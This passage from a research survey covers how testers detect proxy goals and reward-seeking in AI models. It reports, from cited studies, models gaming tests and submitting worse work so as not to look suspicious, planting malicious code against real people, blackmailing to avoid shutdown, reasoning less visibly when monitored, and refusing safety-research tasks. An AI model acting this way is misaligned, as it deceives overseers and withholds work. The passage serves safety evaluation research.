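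A model that had learned to do what reward models rate highly should exploit the five held-out biases too, because it had read about them, while a model that had only picked up the other 46 as habits would have no reason to. The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each held-out bias and found that training made the model exploit those biases more often. Training on comparisons between high-scoring and low-scoring answers generalized better than training only to imitate high-scoring answers.

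The test still worked after the researchers trained the model further to resist questions about its motives. The rate at which it disclosed its objective under automated questioning fell to nearly zero, but it exploited the biases no less often than before. Behaviour in a held-out scenario can therefore reveal a goal even when questioning fails to.

The researchers set out to build a reward-seeker, so the experiment shows that the test can find one, not that ordinary training creates one. The test also depends on the tester controlling what the model has read. For a commercial model, it would be hard to determine which of the grader's preferences the model knows about but has never been rewarded for satisfying.

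### Tests that no honest program can pass

In programming, a tester can check whether a model is pursuing the task or the score by making the two conflict. Suppose the specification is for a function that adds two numbers, but one of the unit tests passes only if 2 and 2 make 5. A correct function fails that test, so a model can pass every test only by writing in a special case, editing the test or interfering with the scoring in some other way. A full pass is therefore evidence that the model is pursuing the proxy. Højmark and colleagues added an impossible test to every problem in a set to confirm that Redwood's two models still cheated after reading the synthetic documents.

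In this design, the pass rate is the rate of cheating. However, a model may reasonably assume that the tests are right and the written specification is out of date, as happens in real software projects. The prompt should therefore state that the specification takes priority, and the model needs some way to report the conflict.

An impossible test also detects *reward hacking*, which is not quite the same as reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two. Reward hacking means taking actions that the designers did not intend but that score well. Reward-seeking means working out what would score well and acting on it. Meinke, who is also one of Højmark's co-authors, gives an example of each combination:

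| | Acts in an unintended way that scores well | Acts as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the score | Hard-codes the answers because that will score higher | Would hard-code the answers but expects a grader to notice |
| Does not reason about the score | The boat that circles for points | Just solves the task |

An impossible test detects both cases in the left-hand column but can't distinguish them. A model that skips every difficult test out of habit would fail it without considering a grader. To separate the two, the tester could tell the model that the tests no longer count towards its score. A reward-seeker that believed this should stop bothering with the tests, while a model with the habit should keep skipping them.

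The top right-hand case is the harder one because the model doesn't cheat when it predicts that it will be caught. An impossible test can expose it only if the model predicts that cheating will go unnoticed.

### Learning to predict the evaluator

Grader mistakes make the problem worse, but it remains even if the grader makes no mistakes during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models trained to answer questions. It defines an answer as *honest* if it is the one the model considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable.

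In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer labels all the training examples correctly, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" give the same answers and earn the same reward. The two goals differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The impossibility theorem has three conditions:

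1. The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is always right in training but wrong in at least some situations outside it.
3. The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

Training may then produce the simulator, because both agents are optimal in training and a method that selects only for optimality may return either. Outside training, the simulator repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

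A companion theorem covers evaluators that already make mistakes in training. If an agent can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every fully capable agent will be a simulator. Suppose the engineer mislabels 20 of 1,000 training examples, always by overlooking the same kind of bug. An honest agent that knows the right answers scores 980 and a simulator scores 1,000. Training now rewards the wrong goal more than the right one, so the reward is misspecified. If the 20 errors were random, no agent could predict them and the simulator would gain nothing.

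The first theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Like the result by Abdel Sadek and colleagues about rare distinguishing levels, it shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Its third condition also limits it, because real training methods are not indifferent. The theorem doesn't apply if the network's inductive bias favours honest answers, or if developers can base their feedback on the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Still, it shows that better labels cannot rule out the bad outcome while the evaluator can be wrong somewhere.

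One possible held-out test uses code with bugs that the engineer missed and that were discovered later when the programs crashed. The tester checks whether the model reports the bugs or repeats the engineer's verdict. As in the test with the moved cheese, the tester also has to show that the model can find such bugs. Otherwise, a wrong answer may only mean that the model missed them too.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

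Varying the relevant feature removed the proxy in CoinRun, but variation may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more diverse. With enough diversity in this toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

A simple calculation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that each training environment has its own useful habit, with a starting weight of 0.1. One general strategy, working out what the grader wants, starts at only 0.001 but works everywhere. Each training step multiplies the weights of the general strategy and of the current environment's habit by 1.1. With 100 steps in total, the result depends on how many environments share them:

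| Environments | Steps in each | Weight of each local habit | Weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,378 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.26 | 13.8 |

With one environment, the habit keeps its lead of 100 to 1. With ten environments, each habit gets only a tenth of the practice, and the general strategy leads by about 53 to 1.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper was led by van der Weij and has authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Most arguments about how training spreads traits have so far been qualitative. The framework aims to make them easier to test, and its measurements would give researchers a common basis for comparing them.

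A trait can spread without the reward ever targeting it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, the change in the average trait $\bar z$ is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is reproductive success, or here the reward, and $\bar w$ is its average. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest. If training increases the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its success, the share that involves the grader rises to $0.12/0.52$, or about 23 percent, after one round. The grader never sees the reasoning, and the trait spreads only because it goes together with success. In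 language models trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates from the equation closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

These arguments explain why a general strategy might beat a collection of narrow habits, but not why that strategy would be reward-seeking. "Do what the user wants" is also general and would gain from variety in the same way. The grader's mistakes could favor reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker scores higher wherever the grader rewards something that users don't want. A larger and more varied set of environments probably contains more of these mistakes.

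The o3 results do not test the toy model's prediction about diversity, because the later checkpoints had just been trained more. A proper test would be to train copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few environments and others on many, and then compare their grader gaps.

### What a large gap shows

The main dispute is over how far the o3 result generalizes. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The first published attempt to repeat it on another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), found no such effect. It tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

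Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either explanation. Testing a version of Olmo trained to please its grader would help distinguish the two. If the method found a large gap in that version, the absence of one in the ordinary model would be much stronger evidence that its training didn't produce reward-seeking. Meinke nevertheless writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which seems too strong while the best measurement comes from one run.

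Højmark and colleagues list further limits. Fine-tuning creates a new model, and they did not check broadly whether it changed anything besides the intended beliefs. Models that recalled the documents when asked about them did not always use that information in a task. The validation models may have learned only surface patterns. An authority the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might outweigh the grader. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted a belief. Random variation is a smaller concern. Each figure comes from one fine-tuned copy per condition, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times with a partly different selection of documents, the rates differed by only 4 to 6 points.

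A model could also show a large gap on the coding choices for a fairly innocent reason. Quotation marks matter little to anyone, so the model might use the grader's preference as a tie-breaker without being willing to give up anything for its approval. The honesty tests are better evidence because following the grader there means giving something up. In one transcript the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, called its own plan "explicit deception", and went ahead with it.

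In work that Højmark and colleagues cite, Anthropic's researchers took their model Claude Fable 5 and directly weakened its internal representation of the grader, without planting any beliefs. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation influences what the model does.

None of this shows whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or pleases the grader as a means to another end, such as stopping developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since they look the same while a grader is watching. Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy", because the model may have no particular concept of training reward and may be trying to please whatever oversight it imagines.

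Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives that would all do well in training:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants as much reward as possible in the current episode.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the reward that follows its current action.
- An *influence-seeker* wants developers to select and deploy it, even if this costs it reward now.
- A *schemer* wants influence only as a means to some further goal.

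Suppose one agent maximizes the total reward for an episode and another maximizes only the reward for its current action. They behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, but they could differ if rewards arrive along the way. If admitting an earlier mistake earns 1 point now but cancels 3 points from a previous step, the first agent would keep quiet because its total would fall by 2. The second would admit the mistake because it counts only the point it earns now.

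Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers and schemers. Developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own training inside an isolated computer system, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers may decide not to deploy it as a result. An influence-seeker or a schemer has reason to decline, because accepting would spoil its chances of deployment. A model with the intended goal would also decline, so the test can reveal a reward-seeker but cannot rule out the other two motives.

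The model also has to believe the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it to behave differently. Redwood Research warns that if they do, the model may learn only to distrust such offers, or training may favour an influence-seeker that turns them down. The same problem applies to any high-quality check that developers keep out of training to catch reward hacking. Once they train on it, it becomes another grader whose approval the model is trained to get.

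## What a passed test does not show

A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one. If a mouse skilfully runs past the cheese to the corner in maze after maze, its goal is almost certainly not the cheese. If it goes to the cheese every time, its goal is not the corner, but the goal could still be any other feature that the cheese's square had in every test maze.

Suppose that before testing, a tester gives a 50 percent probability that the mouse's goal is "get the cheese", 30 percent that it is "go to the corner" and 20 percent that it is "go to the nearest yellow object". The tester then runs 20 mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner and is the only yellow object. If the mouse reaches the cheese in all of them, the tester can rule out the corner, and the probabilities of the other two goals rise to 71 and 29 percent. Another 1,000 mazes of the same kind would not change those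 figures, because both goals predict the same behaviour. If the mouse instead runs to the corner all 20 times, the tester can rule out the cheese as its goal, even if the true goal was not on the list, such as "keep moving up and left".

### Proxies nobody suspected

In practice, the tester may never have thought of colour, and would then take the 20 passes as proof that the agent has the intended goal. Testers of language models have the same problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the limited number of scenarios among the caveats to its sabotage tests.

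A scenario also tests less than it seems to when the model refuses the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research. A model that refuses never reaches the point where a saboteur and an honest assistant would act differently. If a model refuses half of 300 tasks, only 150 of them test for sabotage.

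One way to address the coverage problem is to search automatically for high-regret levels, which doesn't require testers to suspect a particular proxy. Another is to estimate the chance of a kind of failure that hasn't yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimator, from 1953, does this by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If three kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session brings a new kind is 3 in 1,000.

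That figure is unreliable for a developer who checks it after every session and stops testing once it looks low, because frequent checking gives a lucky streak many chances to end the test early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that holds however often the developer looks. Their proof treats testing as a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least $u$. In a simplified version, it works like this:

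1. A gambler starts with 1 unit. Each session multiplies the gambler's money by $1+u$ if no new kind of failure occurs, and by $u$ if one does.
2. While the claim is true, the bets at best break even on average. The gambler then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units.
3. If the gambler does reach 20 units, the developer can reject the claim with 95 percent confidence. For $u = 0.01$, this takes 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure.

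A single new failure would nearly bankrupt this gambler, so the full method splits the money among bets of different sizes and starting times. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than Good-Turing estimates corrected for repeated checking.

The method covers failures that nobody predicted, but someone still has to recognize them when they happen. It also assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as the deployment tasks, or from one that differs in a known way. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent collects the coin nearly every time, so the method would give a bound that shrinks towards zero. That bound would be correct only as long as the coin stayed in its usual place.

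### What 300 clean trials establish

The same limit applies to the simplest statistical question, which is how often an agent might fail if it has passed every trial. An agent with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent passes all of 300 independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99 percent. A developer who deploys the agent for a million uses therefore cannot rule out about 10,000 failures at that confidence level.

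*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* gives a formula for the unlucky case in which $m$ tests miss a failure that then occurs at least once in $N$ uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) writes the failure rate as $\epsilon$, and the probability is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right]$$

With 300 tests and a million uses, it gives the last column of this table:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 300 tests | Average failures in a million uses | Chance that tests miss it and it then occurs |
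|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 1 | 63% |

Getting the upper bound down to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 10 scenarios and runs each 30 times, but the scenario determines whether the agent fails, there are only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Even with 300 separate scenarios, the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those scenarios, and only to the network tested. Training with another seed may produce one of the rare agents with a different goal.

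Repeating a scenario is worthwhile when the agent acts partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it produced its single most likely response, but to 74 percent at least once when 10,000 responses to each were sampled. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 64 percent, so one response per request could not show which model was safer. The study measured failures to refuse rather than proxy goals, but a weak preference for a proxy could stay hidden in the same way.

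Counting failures directly takes many runs at such rates. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Angell and colleagues found eight failures in one count of 100,000 runs. To reduce the number of samples needed, they steer the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, sample from the steered model, and give each answer less weight the more the steering favoured it. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Both methods need a description of the target failure, so neither finds a proxy that nobody has thought of.

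### Forecasting from near misses

A tester who has seen no failures can still learn from how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the *elicitation probability* of each test query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny. On a scale where the highest ones tend to fall on a line, the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

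On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst query by a constant. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent and the worst in 1,000 has 1 percent. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the constant is two thirds. The forecast is 4.6 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst in 100,000.

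Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no test prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50 percent, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. The forecasts gave useful warning of a behaviour the tests had not yet produced, though choosing a multiple-choice answer is quite different from taking the action it describes.

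The experiments extrapolated up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that goal misgeneralization can break this assumption, making a failure that was negligible in training much more common in deployment. Forecasting also requires near misses to extrapolate from. A CoinRun agent that heads for the right-hand end shows none on ordinary levels, however many it plays. Forecasting is therefore most useful after a tester has found scenarios that separate the goals, to estimate how often an agent that usually chooses correctly will choose wrongly.

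### When the model suspects a test

These calculations assume that the agent would behave in deployment as it did in the test. Unlike a maze agent, a language model may recognize that it might be in a test. Recent models often show this *evaluation awareness*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

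A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's own audits provide a narrower figure, for cases where awareness of a test affected a choice. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for Anthropic's previous models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

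Test awareness could make a pass nearly worthless as evidence. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects it may be in a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of 300 trials, only 12 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in those 12, the upper bound on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is 22 percent, rather than the 1 percent obtained by counting all 300. If a model instead notices every test but behaves the same anyway, the bound stays at 1 percent. A tester can't tell from the awareness rate alone which of these cases applies.

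There is some evidence that agents change their behaviour when they think they may be watched or checked. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AISI findings, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without authorization and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

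Evaluators disagree about particular passes for this reason. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo did not think the result was much evidence about its alignment (Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) covers a later dispute. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

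Doubt about whether a model believed a test was real weakens a pass more than a failure. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code during a UK AISI cybersecurity test by attacking real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments for this were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that is too ready to conclude that nothing is real could make the same mistake in deployment.

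The most obvious response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognize. UK AISI built a tool for this that simulates realistic deployment environments. But the tool has to improve as models get better at recognizing tests, and a tester cannot confirm that it worked by reading what the model writes, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an examination of Mythos's internal activity found it doing this.

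Two other replies don't depend on fooling the model. One is contrastive fine-tuning, which changes the model's beliefs about its grader. The other is to examine the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to these internals, so that they can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. Access would also let them use *steering*, which means altering the model's internal activity directly and observing how the model behaves. If weakening the model's sense of being tested leaves its behaviour unchanged, an earlier pass becomes more credible.

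Tests that observe only a model's outputs cannot rule out behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, because the trigger may never come up in testing.

### Training towards the test

A pass is also weaker evidence if the developers trained the model on situations like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this with fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and could reach it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across three such tests.

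The researchers first generated scenarios with the same structure as the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. This lowered the rate at which the model took the bait only to 15 percent. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained the ethical reasons for its choice lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these to about 1 percent. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, so the better test score did not reflect a broader improvement in behaviour.

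In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant never has to resist a temptation of its own. A model trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did best overall on an automated alignment assessment. If two models get the same score on the blackmail test, that score is therefore much better evidence about the one that was not trained on anything like the test.

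The released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, because the two released models also differ in other ways.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that this could be worse for a reward-seeker, because training on a failed scenario may teach the model only what graders want in that kind of scenario and leave its preference for their approval intact. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

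Developers can also train towards a test without putting anything like it in the training data, by repeating the training until an agent passes. Suppose that a tenth of training runs produce an agent with the intended goal, and that the other agents pass the test by luck 5 percent of the time. The developers will then end up with a faulty agent in about 31 percent of cases. If the agent they chose also passes a second, independent test, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 2 percent. The second test helps only when faulty agents pass by luck, because an agent will pass both tests if it follows a proxy goal that neither test distinguishes from the intended one.

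### What a network's internals add

Because behavioural tests leave these gaps, many researchers want to look for the goal inside the network. Mini and colleagues did this with the maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They identified 11 channels that track the cheese, then removed the cheese from the maze and set a single number in one of those channels to a high value, at the point corresponding to another square. This often sent the agent to the chosen part of the maze, even though that layer of the network has 32,768 such numbers.

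This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the channel and the cheese, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the channel. To measure the effect, they averaged the probability of each correct move along the direct path to a target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. The edits were also less effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. A tester who disabled the 11 channels therefore could not conclude that the agent no longer sought cheese. Similarly, a tester who looks for a proxy and finds no trace of it cannot conclude that the agent has none.

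With language models, reading information out of the network has so far been easier than showing that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues studied a model that sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing. They trained *probes*, small separate networks that learn to predict facts from the model's internal activity, to predict whether each square of the grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better of two types of probe was right for about 70 percent of squares, and even in 15-by-15 grids its top prediction for the goal's position was less than two squares off on average. It was less accurate at locating walls.

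The researchers used these decoded maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, and behaviour alone is often not enough to tell which. But this figure needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a fair number of wrong moves would be right on a slightly wrong map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one overall, which suggests that the probe misses information that the model has.

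The probes had no category for the key, so the evidence that it attracted the model is entirely behavioural. In grids with two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs when a useless key lay on one route and in 75.5 percent when there was no key, although a slightly larger share of its individual moves was optimal with the key present. A tester who relied only on the probes would have learned that the model represented the goal's approximate location, but would have learned nothing about this distraction.

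Being able to read a map from a model's internal activity also does not prove that the model uses the map to make its choices. Arghal and colleagues replaced internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The information may be spread over many layers, or the probes may have found a copy that the model does not use to decide.

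Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, are even weaker evidence, as the misleading maps for the Pong agents showed. They can show that an object matters without showing what the network uses it for. A probe shows more specifically what information is present, and an edit that predictably redirects behaviour is the best evidence that the information guides the agent.

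Editing the network can still mislead if it produces a state that no real maze would, so internal findings are most useful when they suggest a new behavioural test. For example, if the maze agent is attracted to cheese that looks close on the screen, as it appears to be, it should go to the cheese more often when the cheese is just behind a wall than when it is far away on the screen, even if the path is equally long. A tester can check this by building both kinds of maze and counting how often the agent goes to the cheese in each.

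## How these tests fit into out-of-distribution evaluation

Held-out scenario testing is a narrow branch of out-of-distribution evaluation, much of which researchers developed for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The methods for detecting shortcuts in classifiers carry over to agents fairly well, but the most common measure, average accuracy after a distribution shift, can miss a proxy goal entirely.

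### Shortcuts in classifiers

The usual reference for *shortcut learning* is a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) summarizes the idea that a model exploiting a shortcut does well on test data from the same source as its training data but fails when the data distribution shifts.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a toy demonstration with two categories. An object's shape determines its category, and its colour agrees with the category with probability $p$ in training but only $1-p$ in the test. With $p$ at 0.98, the trained classifier scored nearly 99 percent in training and 14 percent in the test. A rule that used only shape scored about 85 percent on both. A rule that used only colour would have scored 98 percent in training and 2 percent in the test, so the classifier was still using shape a little.

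Training favoured the shortcut here because colour predicted the category better than shape did. A developer who wants the shape rule has to give up about 14 points of training accuracy. In CoinRun, a case of underspecification, an agent with the intended goal would have performed just as well in training. A developer can't tell from a bad test result alone which of the two cases applies.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes two types of shift. In a *subpopulation shift*, a known feature correlates with the label, and the test uses examples where the correlation doesn't hold. CelebA, a collection of face photographs, contains very few blond men, so classifiers trained to detect blond hair typically learn to use gender. In a *domain shift*, the test data come from a new source. Camelyon17 has training images of tissue from three hospitals and test images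 from a fourth, where staining or sample collection may differ.

Subpopulation shift resembles a held-out scenario more closely, since the tester knows which feature to separate from the label. However, CelebA's training data include some blond men, whereas the CoinRun agents never saw a misplaced coin in training. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) treats the second situation as the extreme case, a perfect spurious correlation in which some combinations of feature and label are missing from the training data.

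### Scoring the worst group

Waterbirds is a standard test of this type. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in most training images the background matches the bird. Bird and background together define four groups. The tool-use study by Yang and colleagues takes its scoring from the framework that Sagawa and colleagues proposed for such groups in 2019:

$$R_{\max} = \max_{g} R_g \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{spurious}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}}$$

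Here $R_g$ is the model's average error in group $g$, and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is its average error over all examples. Suppose two classifiers each sort 1,000 images. The first relies mostly on the background, and the second relies only on the bird.

| Group | Images | Errors, background classifier | Errors, bird classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 9 (2%) | 45 (10%) |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 9 (2%) | 45 (10%) |
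| Waterbird on land | 50 | 40 (80%) | 5 (10%) |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) |
| All images | 1,000 | 88 (8.8%) | 100 (10%) |

The background classifier has the lower average error, but its gap is 71.2 percentage points, while the other classifier's is zero. Real gaps are noisier than these. With 50 images in a group, an error rate of 10 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the worst of several small groups will usually look bad partly by chance.

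The worst group can also score worst for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, for example because landbirds photographed over water tend to be small and far away. To test for a shortcut more specifically, *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, measures how often the model predicts the label associated with a suspected cue when the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. It compares that rate with the rate when the cue is absent. In the bird example, the background classifier labels 60 percent of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 2 percent of landbirds on land. With these group sizes, the difference is more than 14 standard errors.

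*UNMASK* uses this comparison only as a screen, to decide which cues are worth the effort of making edited examples. Naturally occurring examples with and without a cue also differ in other ways, and an edited pair removes most of those differences, as in Yang and colleagues' questions with and without a line resembling a web index entry. The screen also requires contradicting examples. CoinRun's training levels contain none, so a tester has to start with edited levels.

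Tests like Waterbirds remain hard. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that most existing adaptation methods did poorly on three such tests, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's method improved on ordinary training by 38.9 percent on Waterbirds and 49.5 percent on CelebA, but by only 6.6 percent on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits.

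A ColoredMNIST experiment parallels the CoinRun result with 2 percent of coins moved, because in both, more variety helped only when it broke the correlation between the proxy and the intended target. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), colour predicted the label in two sets of digits, with strengths of 90 and 80 percent, and predicted the opposite label in a third. Standard methods did well on the first two sets and badly on the third. Adding another set in which colour predicted the usual label, with a strength of 70 percent, left worst-case performance far below typical performance. Adding a set in which colour predicted the opposite label brought the two much closer together.

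### Shifts in reinforcement learning

Kirk and colleagues surveyed generalization in reinforcement learning in 2021. Procgen, one of the field's standard tests, evaluates agents on new levels made by the same generator as the training levels. Langosco and colleagues describe Procgen as built to study generalization to tasks *within* the training distribution.

Tests that leave the training distribution can be sorted by what they change:

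- The layout or the starting position changes when a tester moves the coin.
- The observations change when the agent's view turns upside down.
- The rules change when the wall at the end of a CoinRun level lets the character through.
- The reward changes when something that used to earn points no longer does.

A tester learns little from the last type, a change in reward, once an agent has finished training, because the agent cannot respond to the new reward unless its observations include it. For the other types, the type of change does not determine whether the test can expose a proxy. Moving the coin and rearranging the platforms both alter the layout, but only moving the coin produces distinguishing levels.

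### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, with a strong correlation across a wide range of models. The data included variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite pictures, photographs from wildlife cameras, and a synthetic task of estimating how objects are positioned. If shortcuts were common and harmful, one might expect the opposite result, with the models that score best on familiar data suffering most from a shift.

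The formal version says that for every model $f$ in the comparison,

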